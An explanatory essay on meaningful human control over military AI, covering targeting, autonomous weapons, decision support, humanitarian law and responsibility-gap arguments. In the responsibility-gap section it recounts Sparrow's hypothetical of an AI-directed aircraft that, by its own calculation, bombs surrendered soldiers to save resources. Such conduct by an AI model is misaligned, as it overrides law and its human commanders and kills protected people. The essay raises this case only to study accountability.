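# Human agency and meaningful human control over military AI: from principle to guidelines, tests and organisation

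## Where people decide when military AI is used

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have real, not just nominal, control over the use of force when armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats, officers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over it for more than a decade, at first mainly about weapons that select their own targets. Since 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the discussion has widened to AI used in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine have drawn particular attention to software that advises commanders. Governments broadly accept that people must keep some control over decisions about force, but they disagree about how to word this requirement, whether to make it binding law, and what it would require of a given crew with a given machine. To follow that dispute,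 one needs to know where in an attack people make decisions and which of those decisions a machine can take over or shape.

### One targeting decision from start to finish

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, though their doctrines differ in the details. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting the objective, developing a list of targets and matching weapons to them, executing the mission, and assessing the result.

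In an invented case, a rocket launcher on the back of a lorry keeps firing at a port, and a commander sets the objective of reopening it. AI matters least at this point. Blanchard and Bruun think direct machine support for setting such high-level aims is still mostly an aspiration, although war games run with AI may influence the aims indirectly.

In the second phase the staff look for the launcher. They have far more drone video, radar tracks and phone records than analysts can go through by hand, and their software flags a farmyard to which the same lorry has returned on three nights. The staff put the lorry on the target list, estimate how many civilians are likely to be near it, and choose a weapon. In the third phase the force finds the lorry again, checks that it is still the launcher, and attacks. Afterwards analysts compare before-and-after images, perhaps again with software, to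 judge whether the launcher is out of action and what else the strike hit. In real operations the phases overlap, and after a failed strike the search starts again.

The second and third phases contain five separate tasks, and the split between person and machine can differ from task to task.

| Function | What a person may do | What a machine may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | An analyst notices the lorry in drone video | Software scans video and phone data and flags the farmyard |
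| Identify | An analyst concludes that it carries rockets, not hay | A classifier matches the image to a stored profile of the launcher |
| Select | An officer picks this lorry from several candidates | Software ranks the candidates, or the weapon itself picks whatever fits its profile |
| Approve | A commander authorises a strike on this lorry, or on any such launcher in a given area | Nothing, but it can frame the choice put to the commander |
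| Engage | A crew fires and guides the weapon | The weapon releases force or homes in by itself |

Approval does not pass to the machine in the way the other four functions do. When a weapon selects its own targets, the commander gives approval earlier and for a general type of target, and the weapon later applies that approval to a particular lorry the commander has never seen.

### Two kinds of system

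An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It compares sensor data with a target profile that people have stored in it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces automatic air defence to the 1960s, when navies feared that crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The current worry is about machine learning, which might let such weapons work in cluttered, changing surroundings and against individual people. Armed forces want autonomous weapons for their speed, reach and persistence, and because a weapon that needs no radio link still works when the enemy jams communications.

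To attack the launcher, the force might send a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that circles over an area and dives into its target. Suppose its operators set it to strike anything matching the launcher's profile within a ten-kilometre square for one hour. The operators have then chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but which object is hit depends on the munition's sensors and software.

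A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. It can describe a situation (which vehicles are in a district), predict what will happen (a convoy will probably turn north) or prescribe an action (which target to strike first, and with which bomb). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such tools back to the 1970s. The early ones ran on hand-built decision trees, while developers now train them on large bodies of data. One current product, MetaConstellation from the US company Palantir, merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, runs image recognition over them, and takes questions in plain English. In Gaza, Israel has reportedly used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to recommend targets, and another, "Where's Daddy?", to alert operators when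 someone already marked as a target reaches a given place.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems raise the same question about human control, although in theory they carry different risks. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a milk lorry for a launcher attacks the lorry unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts.

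The software has shaped the decision before the person comes to it. An officer who ranks the options on a screen cannot weigh those the software left out, or the context it removed as noise. When a system produces recommendations faster than staff can examine them, each gets less thought, and armed forces buy these systems largely for their speed. Staff may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Blanchard and Bruun warn that together these effects may make the operator a passive approver and the software a *de facto* autonomous weapon.

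That is the worst case, but the same tools can help a careful staff. A system that maps hospitals and water mains can improve the estimate of civilian harm, and one that sorts routine video can give analysts more time to think. Whether the tools help depends a good deal on the set-up around the software. With the US Patriot air-defence missile, for example, the operator in manual mode fires at the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself, using the same missile and radar. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI" in general, since an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. The Patriot example is a reason to name the mode as well, because the mode determines whether the operator or the system fires.

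### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in relation to a decision loop. A person "in the loop" must authorise the use of force. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may intervene to stop it. When people are "out of the loop" (also called "off the loop"), the system finds, selects and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these labels, in order, to the US policy terms semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons.

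Each label describes a person's position at one moment but omits most of what matters about the decision. Somebody in the loop may have studied the farmyard for an hour before authorising a strike, or may be approving targets from a software-compiled list at a few seconds each. The US category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch, as long as an operator picked the target. "On the loop" does not specify how long the person has to intervene, or whether the screen shows anything that would give them a reason to. On the French Crotale air-defence system, the operator has a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor. Bode finds that across air-defence systems, a person in or on the loop often has only a couple of seconds to decide.

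The term "out of the loop" misleads in the other direction by understating the human role. People still chose the target profile, marked the area on the map and activated the system, although it is debatable whether those choices amount to control.

The labels can also be hard to apply to a real weapon. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack militias in March 2020 without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, answered that the operator performs every mission in full, with a "man in the loop". Yet STM had earlier advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes. These capabilities do not establish how the forces used it in Libya.

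A separate policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), argues more broadly that talk of humans and "the loop" focuses on the end of the process and draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. A person added at the end may have no real influence on the decision. The loop labels are still useful for describing who has to operate which control, but for little else.

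### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever technology an attacker uses. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
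- **Precautions in attack.** They must take constant care to spare civilians. That includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Proportionality most clearly requires evaluative judgement, meaning a judgement of worth as well as of fact. No formula can weigh the deaths of farmhands against the days a port stays open. Distinction requires this kind of judgement in some cases more than others. Recognising a rocket launcher in open desert is close to pattern-matching, but deciding whether a man with a rifle is fighting, guarding his goats or trying to surrender depends on reading his behaviour in context. For precautions, checking a map reference is routine, but deciding how much further checking is "feasible" while the launcher reloads requires judgement.

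Before the present wave of AI, people already disagreed about whether legal judgements in war could be left to machines. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note on unmanned systems that treated proportionality and distinction as very hard problems for a machine, which some form of artificial intelligence would probably have to solve. The campaign group Article 36 objected to the word "solve", arguing in *Killer Robots* (2013) that nobody can state where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies, and that the law gets its force from human beings who could break the rules and choose to comply. On this view, even a machine that always gave acceptable answers would change what the law is.

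A commander can weigh the attack before launch and leave the weapon to carry out the decision, as long as the facts don't change. Suppose the commander checks the ten-kilometre square at noon and finds the farm empty, and a family comes home at twelve-forty. The assessment was sound at noon, but it is out of date by the time the weapon acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun identify this as the particular legal difficulty with autonomous weapons, and it gets worse the longer the weapon runs and the more its surroundings change. With decision support, the person assesses the attack at the right moment but may rely too heavily on a probability score. In either case, legal responsibility stays with people and states and cannot pass to a machine.

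### Two rival phrases

The vocabulary of the debate goes back to two documents written within six months of each other. On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group, thought the approach seemed calculated to pre-empt Human Rights Watch's argument for a ban, which was that robots could never satisfy distinction and proportionality.

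The other phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but pointed out that it was nearly empty, since somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. Its April 2013 paper therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set out minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing the object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control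 has to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

The phrases sound alike but can give different results. The American phrase sets a design requirement on a sliding scale. The Congressional Research Service explains that this standard does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The munition over the ten-kilometre square could therefore pass if the commander understood it and had judged the situation well beforehand. Article 36 ties control to the single attack. An attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 no longer considers control meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely assessment of target and context. Under this standard, the result for the munition depends on whether its hour over the square counts as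 one attack or several.

Neither side has dropped its wording. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) keeps the sentence about human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed chance to clear up its ambiguities. On 18 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control". Days later, the legal news service Jurist, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Meanwhile, the UN talks have produced a compromise wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

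### Control, judgement and agency

That compromise blurs the difference between control and judgement. Control concerns whether a person can direct, limit or stop a system. Judgement concerns the thinking behind a decision, such as whether the port is worth the risk to the farm. Either can exist without the other. A commander may weigh an attack carefully and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall, while an operator with an abort switch that always works may never think about when to use it.

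A growing number of researchers prefer a third word, agency, which covers both. Bode prefers it because "control" suggests one person steering one machine, whereas people and software now share parts of the thinking, in many roles and over years of development. But agency spread over that many people is harder to check than control over an attack, and a critic could fairly ask who was supposed to stop the strike.

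The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) offers a definition precise enough to work with. The project, based at the University of Southern Denmark, drew on 49 specialists from technical, military, legal, political and civil-society backgrounds. It defines human agency as a capacity with three parts, all of them necessary:

1. to understand a system, and reasonably foresee what it will do and cause in the relevant context;
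2. to deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time;
3. to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

Some of the specialists said this seems to describe the moment of use. The project intends it to apply to everyone involved over a system's life, so an engineer who sets an error threshold can also exercise agency or fail to exercise it.

A scenario from the project's workshops shows how each part can be lost. A navy is developing a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles that track and classify objects and send information to operators, who may then decide on an attack. In one version, an operator who recognises a harmless object can update the swarm during the mission, after which the vehicles send no more queries about that object. After a dozen such updates, an operator coming on shift may have plenty of time and a working abort command but still lack the first part, because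 they cannot foresee what the swarm will now ignore.

The second fails if the vehicles send everything they record to an operator who understands the system well, but the full picture arrives late because bandwidth under water is scarce. The third fails if the operator sees in good time that the swarm has classed a fishing boat as hostile and decides to call the vehicles off, but they have gone out of signal range.

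Fixing one problem can create another. In the scenario, the alternative to giving the operator a late picture is to let software on the vehicles choose which data to send first. The operator then gets some information in time to act on it, but no longer knows what the software left out.

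## Why the principle does not settle cases by itself

A navy could accept the AutoPractices Project's definition of agency in full and still not know whether its crews may leave a gun on automatic. This is partly because "control" is an imprecise word, and partly because people want human control over weapons for several reasons. An arrangement that satisfies one of those reasons can be useless for another.

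Three invented cases help show this. A warship's crew sets its close-range gun to automatic, and the gun fires at anything that approaches fast and low like an anti-ship missile, with only seconds to respond. A commander launches a loitering munition that nobody can recall. It searches a ten-kilometre square for an hour and dives at any radar whose signal matches a stored profile of the enemy's air defences. A headquarters uses software to rank suspected enemy fighters from phone and movement data, and an officer approves or rejects each name in turn.

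On several of the accounts below, the list is the most worrying of the three cases, though it would be the least worrying if all that mattered were having a person in the loop. The list has a person in the loop for every strike, the gun has at most a supervisor, and the munition has nobody.

### Four reasons for wanting control

People who call for meaningful human control usually specify who should exercise it and when. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, complains that they rarely explain why it is needed. She distinguishes five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, the consent of the people affected, and public trust in an institution. The first three matter most for weapons, and lawful conduct is a fourth reason to keep weapons under human control.

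If the aim is safety, the person belongs wherever people and machine together make the fewest harmful mistakes, and finding that place is an empirical question. For the ship's gun, it may well be outside the firing step, because a sailor who had to confirm each missile would often confirm it too late.

An attack is lawful only if the commander's judgements about distinction and proportionality still hold when the weapon strikes. On the open sea they often will. A ten-kilometre square containing a civilian airport needs closer monitoring, and for a list of named targets, someone has to check the evidence against each person.

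Where human control sits matters less if its purpose is to make someone responsible. Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary assignment of control can serve this purpose if it is clear, and strict legal liability could fall on an owner who never touched the system. But to deserve moral blame, a person must have known enough. On most accounts, dignity requires a human to be the last link in the chain leading to the death.

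Suppose trials showed that the list contained fewer wrong names when the officer did not change it. People who wanted the officer there for safety would then remove him, while those who wanted him there for the sake of dignity would keep him and probably give him more time per name. A third purpose, which few people would admit to, is to make the institution appear to be in control. Davidovic notes that institutions sometimes benefit from this appearance alone, and an officer can provide it by approving every name without reading it.

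### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly bear responsibility for it. The term comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that such gaps open when engineers design a system to adapt to its surroundings, so that no one can fully predict what it will do. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) used the idea to argue against autonomous weapons. It imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The bombing follows from the AI's calculations rather than a malfunction, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the attack.

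1. Killing in war is permissible only by means that leave someone who can justly bear responsibility for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the system's limits, or if it has since learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer in a way that would count as punishment.
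5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

The opening premise is based on respect. Sparrow writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, we treat the enemy like vermin. A dead soldier's relatives are also entitled to know who killed the soldier and why.

The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. The steps about programmers and commanders work only for a machine that in some real sense chooses for itself, and Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of his day were more like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for stray shells. One of his examples, the US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, is close to our munition. It was meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as surface-to-air missile systems and to pick one of three warhead settings by itself. By Sparrow's reasoning, the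 commander still seems responsible for a weapon like that, as long as it does not learn and revise its aims.

For more advanced machines, he compares commanding them to sending child soldiers into battle. Children are independent enough that their commander does not control them, but too immature to be blamed for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison instead shows that the commander is responsible. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he armed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result.

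Sparrow could answer that a careful commander with a well-tested machine is nothing like Kony. For that case Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be once people have weighed its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, since a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Likewise, a company that knowingly sells a drug with rare, serious side effects stays responsible for them, though it may have done nothing blameworthy. By this reasoning, autonomous weapons would leave a gap in blame but not in responsibility, and the moral question becomes whether they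 spread risk fairly.

This is a good reply where someone has measured how often the weapon errs in the conditions where it is used. For a learning system in a new place, that error rate is unknown, so nobody can say whether a given death fell within the tolerance. The reply also leaves open who may set the tolerance on behalf of the people exposed to the weapon.

Others look to military organisation. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already provides a way to allocate responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that an office-holder accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Sparrow had objected that blaming the officer means punishing her for things she could not control. Her prior consent makes that less unfair to her, but it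 is doubtful that it gives the relatives of an enemy who was killed what they are owed, because they learn who accepted responsibility but not why he died.

Keeping a person at the end of the process does not remove the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires based on icons that an AI has labelled friend or foe, and asks who is responsible when the labels are wrong. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives a civilian example. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited but opaque system, which turns out to be biased against Black women. Herbert did not know enough to be blamed. He cannot explain why the system ranked the applicant low, and the decision does not express his own values. An officer working down a target list can be in the same position if he cannot explain why a particular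 man is on it, even though he can explain why he trusted the software.

Unlike Herbert, the officer may know that the list is opaque. If he does, it matters how he came to be approving names he could not check, and who put him in that position.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, build that earlier choice into the definition of control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions, under which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. The reasons requirement rules out an agoraphobic who knows she should go out to help an injured neighbour but cannot make herself do it, and the ownership requirement rules out someone acting under brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt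 both requirements to people who act through machines.

The **tracking** condition is that the system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "System" here includes the operators as well as the device. Part of the test is about facts, and it comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. The system tracks P if two conditionals hold:

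- if P were true, the system would report P;
- if P were false, the system would not report P.

The system must stay correct as circumstances vary, so one correct report is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies very well but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The system must also act on the facts as the relevant people's reasons require, for example by changing the plan if there are children at the target.

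The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person must understand both. If the programmers know the system's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept their duty but overestimate the system, nobody meets the condition. Tracing can lead back from an operator who could do nothing at the time to someone who could have prevented the situation, just as a drunk driver remains responsible for a crash because he chose to drink beforehand.

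Neither condition requires a person at the moment of firing. The two philosophers agree here with Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control even if no human takes part in the engagement. But they doubt that the procedures are enough, because ordering a general to understand everything relevant to the weapon's use does not ensure that she will. She would have to judge the weapon's precision, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the enemy's chances of tampering with it, whether her staff could switch it off in time, and how well the operators were trained.

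Control in this sense also does not guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as under meaningful human control. She has committed a crime and is clearly responsible for it.

Wood (2026) uses a thermostat to object to the tracking condition in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He imagines setting his office temperature and forgetting that a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold. The thermostat cannot respond to that moral reason, yet he controls it, and the fault is his for forgetting. Nor does any rule of international law require a weapon to respond to reasons. The objection works against anyone who expects the device to do the tracking alone. It is weaker if the system includes the person and the room, since someone can then meet the condition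 by arranging the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. But they also argue that current robots fail because they "cannot track the reasoning required by international law". Wood's objection applies to that argument because it expects the machine alone to meet a condition that they elsewhere apply to the whole system.

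The ship's gun can pass both conditions if the surrounding air is clear of airliners and the captain knows what the gun might mistake for a missile. Whether the munition passes depends on what is in the square. If the civilian airport's radar resembles the stored profile and nobody has excluded it, tracking fails. The list can fail both conditions. Its software may rely on a misleading cue, like the snow, such as a habit of changing phones that smugglers and taxi drivers share with fighters, and the officer may not understand the software well enough to notice.

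### The dignity argument

Better sensors or training would answer many of the objections so far. They would not answer the view, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See among others, that it is wrong to put a machine in control of a person's life or death however advanced the machine is. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. We owe even a lawful enemy the respect of having someone recognise him as a person and decide, on that basis, that he may be killed.
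2. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person. It matches data to a profile.
3. When a weapon makes the last selection, no human being has made that decision about the man who dies.
4. So the killing wrongs him, even if he was a lawful target and no bystander came to harm.

This overlaps with Sparrow's point about vermin but is more demanding. If a general agreed in advance to take responsibility for every death her weapons caused, there would be someone to hold responsible, but she would still not have decided about any of the people killed.

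One objection is that the argument condemns too much, since a gunner who shells a trench also has no idea who is in it. Defenders can accept part of this, as Sparrow does for anti-personnel mines, which he thinks are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who is killed. They can reply that the gunner at least decided to attack the people in that trench at that moment, while the munition's commander decided on a category of target. The difference is small, and it gets smaller as the search area and flying time shrink.

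Another objection is that a machine does not decide anything and is only the tool of someone who does. This slightly misses the point, because the argument needs only the claim that no human decided about this person, which can be true whether or not the machine decided anything. According to its abstract, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects a related argument that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

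People can also disagree about how to weigh lives saved against human dignity. Simpson and Müller report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin considers using robots in war justified if it leads to fewer deaths than using people. Someone who believes the dignity argument can accept all of Arkin's numbers and still reject his conclusion, so field trials will not settle the disagreement.

The argument does not apply to the ship's gun, since a missile has no dignity. The munition is a harder case because it targets a radar that may have a crew. *Meaningful human command* (2023) recounts that the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and apply force to human targets, but it is unclear whether such a ban would protect the crew. The list satisfies the letter of the argument, because a human being approves each death. But Davidovic adds that the human must be the proximate cause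 "in a meaningful sense", and an officer who gives each name twenty seconds has hardly recognised the people on the list.

### Control set before launch

Wood defends weapons like the munition against the charge that nobody controls them. Machines, he argues, take inputs and produce outputs, so the useful question is whether people can use a given machine to carry out their own intentions. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

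1. People control a tool if they understand it well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do, and can set limits that narrow what it might do.
2. They can set such limits before launch.
3. A bad result within those limits shows that they did not control the outcome, which is true of nearly every human action.
4. So a weapon can be under meaningful human control while nobody is able to watch it or stop it.

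Control depends mostly on the limits placed on the weapon's use. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander therefore keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when farmers are not working but tanks are still operating. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she might switch off the seismic sensor. Where traffic is mixed, she might add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before the weapon attacks. The weapon's range and warhead size also rule out some outcomes. *Meaningful human command* takes a similar approach to actions too fast to supervise, using "advance control directives" that people draw up before deployment.

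In Wood's terms, a weapon used in this way is a will-extending system, because it carries out a decision that a person has really made. With a will-offloading system, people hand over the judgement itself, and his main example is AI decision support. The recommendation comes first and frames the person's thinking, and people often trust it more than their own judgement. An officer who defers to the list is not controlling anything, even though every strike needs his approval. Wood adds that good design and training can prevent this.

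Wood accuses Article 36 and Human Rights Watch of writing a disguised ban. He argues that requiring direct human control over every individual attack would prohibit automatic missile defences that navies have relied on for decades. This objection depends on how narrowly one reads "attack". Article 36 allows one attack to include several target objects, and Wood notes that in law an attack can be a larger concerted effort, so a ship's defence against one salvo might count as a single attack.

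His conclusion assumes that commanders act in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and does not imply that a controlled weapon is permissible. Within these limits, the case for the ship's gun is strong, but two doubts remain about the munition.

One problem is that "control" can come to mean very little. Wood holds that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely negligent with it, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence on competence and foresight. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) draws the line elsewhere. In its example, an expert archer who senses the wind and shoots in a lull controls the shot. If the arrow had stabilisers that steered it back to its planned path, it would still act in accordance with human intent but would no longer be under human control.

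The other doubt is that Wood's comparison of autonomous weapons with decision support may partly be a comparison of good users with bad ones. His user of an autonomous weapon has thought through the targets, the bystanders and the weapon's faults before launching it, while his user of decision support defers to the machine. But a hurried commander can accept a default search area as thoughtlessly as a hurried officer accepts a name on a target list, and a careful officer can reject half the list.

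### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each account to the cases as described. The munition does not learn in flight, and the officer has little time and cannot see why the software chose a name.

| Account | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Approved target list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility gap | No gap; the captain answers for it | No gap; the commander answers, as for artillery | A gap may open behind the officer |
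| Tracking and tracing | Passes in clear surroundings with an informed captain | Depends on what else is in the square and what the commander understands | Likely to fail, despite the approvals |
| Dignity | Does not apply to missiles | Fails on a strict view if the radar has a crew | Passes in form; fails if the approval is empty |
| Will-extension | Passes | Passes if the commander set competent limits | Likely to fail as will-offloading |

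The accounts differ least on the gun, which is also the fastest of the three and gives a human the least to do. They differ most on the munition, which passes for those who think it is enough to decide on a category of target, a place and an hour, but fails for those who want a decision about the people at the radar.

Only the dignity view requires a person in the loop, and only when the targets are people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why having one is never sufficient under a demanding account of control. The person may be able to act on one part of a process but not on the parts that matter morally, or may lack the information or options to do more than press a button when a light comes on. According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, operators may in some ways have less control than anyone else involved, because developers and commanders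 have already decided so much.

### Three sources of indeterminacy

Some entries in the table are open only because the case leaves out facts. Whether the munition tracks the relevant reasons depends on which radars are in the square, how similar their signals are, and how often the seeker has confused them in tests. The standard also varies with the setting. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. More detailed guidance can remove most of this context-dependence by naming the facts someone has to establish and the conditions that rule out a use. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into elements that include awareness, control of the context, predictability and accountability, and a staff can turn each into questions it can answer. Some uncertainty will remain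 because no test covers every situation, but people will know what they are uncertain about.

Diplomacy also keeps the principle vague. States that want to ban a munition and states that want to have it can sign the same sentence only if it does not settle whether the munition is allowed. Enemark told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that disputes over terms have often held up the UN talks. Wood suspects that the talks moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" because some states found the older phrase too political. An armed force can remove this vagueness for its own purposes by writing down what it will count as control over each weapon. But its definition does not bind anyone else, and careful drafting by experts cannot replace an agreement that governments have withheld.

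Moral disagreement is harder to resolve. People who know all the facts about the munition and use words the same way may still disagree about whether its commander has decided enough about the radar's crew, how many mistaken strikes are tolerable, and whether people who gain nothing from the attack should bear the risk.

Kozlovski adds that the reasons may fail to settle the matter even for one conscientious person. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski's military example is an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions, who might reasonably negotiate or punish. A programmer could give justice, deterrence and reconciliation a number each and have the software compute the best response, but would have to invent the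 unit of measurement. This is a problem for tracking, because a system cannot respond correctly to a ranking of reasons that does not exist. It is also a problem for tracing, because software that lists the reasons for its recommendation may not help the officer understand why those reasons should prevail over equally respectable ones on the other side.

One remedy Kozlovski discusses is to choose a more precise version of a vague standard and keep to it. An armed force might forbid the munition within five kilometres of any known civilian radar. This would usefully give crews a clear answer that is the same across units. But someone has to choose five kilometres over three, weighing risk to the airport against risk to the pilots whom enemy radars threaten. Guidance can determine who makes that choice and what they must know first, but it cannot show that five kilometres is the right distance.

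## What the official texts require

The official texts almost never give a numerical limit, such as five kilometres. They mostly combine a general phrase about human judgement or control with narrower duties on design, review and approval. An auditor can check many of these duties even though the general phrase is vague. The texts differ considerably in whom they bind and who may set them aside.

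### Finding the duty in a sentence

The US sentence on "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires only that weapons be "designed to allow" people to exercise that judgement. The duty falls on those who specify, build and approve the weapon, and they comply if it gives a commander a real chance to exercise judgement, whether or not she does. A separate sentence requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

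The verb shows how firm a duty is. "Will" in a Pentagon directive and "must" in British defence rules are orders, while "should" leaves some room to decline. Duties also differ in whether an outsider can observe compliance. An inspector can watch whether a trained operator finds the control that deactivates the weapon, but cannot tell whether the level of judgement was "appropriate" until someone has written down what is appropriate for that weapon. The exceptions need as much attention as the rule, because a strict duty is weaker if an official can waive it.

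The law of armed conflict already binds states, whatever they agree about AI. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty with more than 170 parties, obliges them to take the precautions in attack described earlier and, under Article 36, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its policy requires legal reviews. The protocol does not mention human control, but it addresses the duty of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers generally take this to mean people, and much of the argument at the UN is about whether that is enough.

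### The elements adopted in September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted by consensus a set of "elements of an instrument". The group's mandate required it not to prejudge the nature of that instrument, so the elements could be used in a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. They are not currently binding.

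The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week at a preparatory meeting. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they include:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
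- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and a specification of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk at various stages of the lifecycle, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

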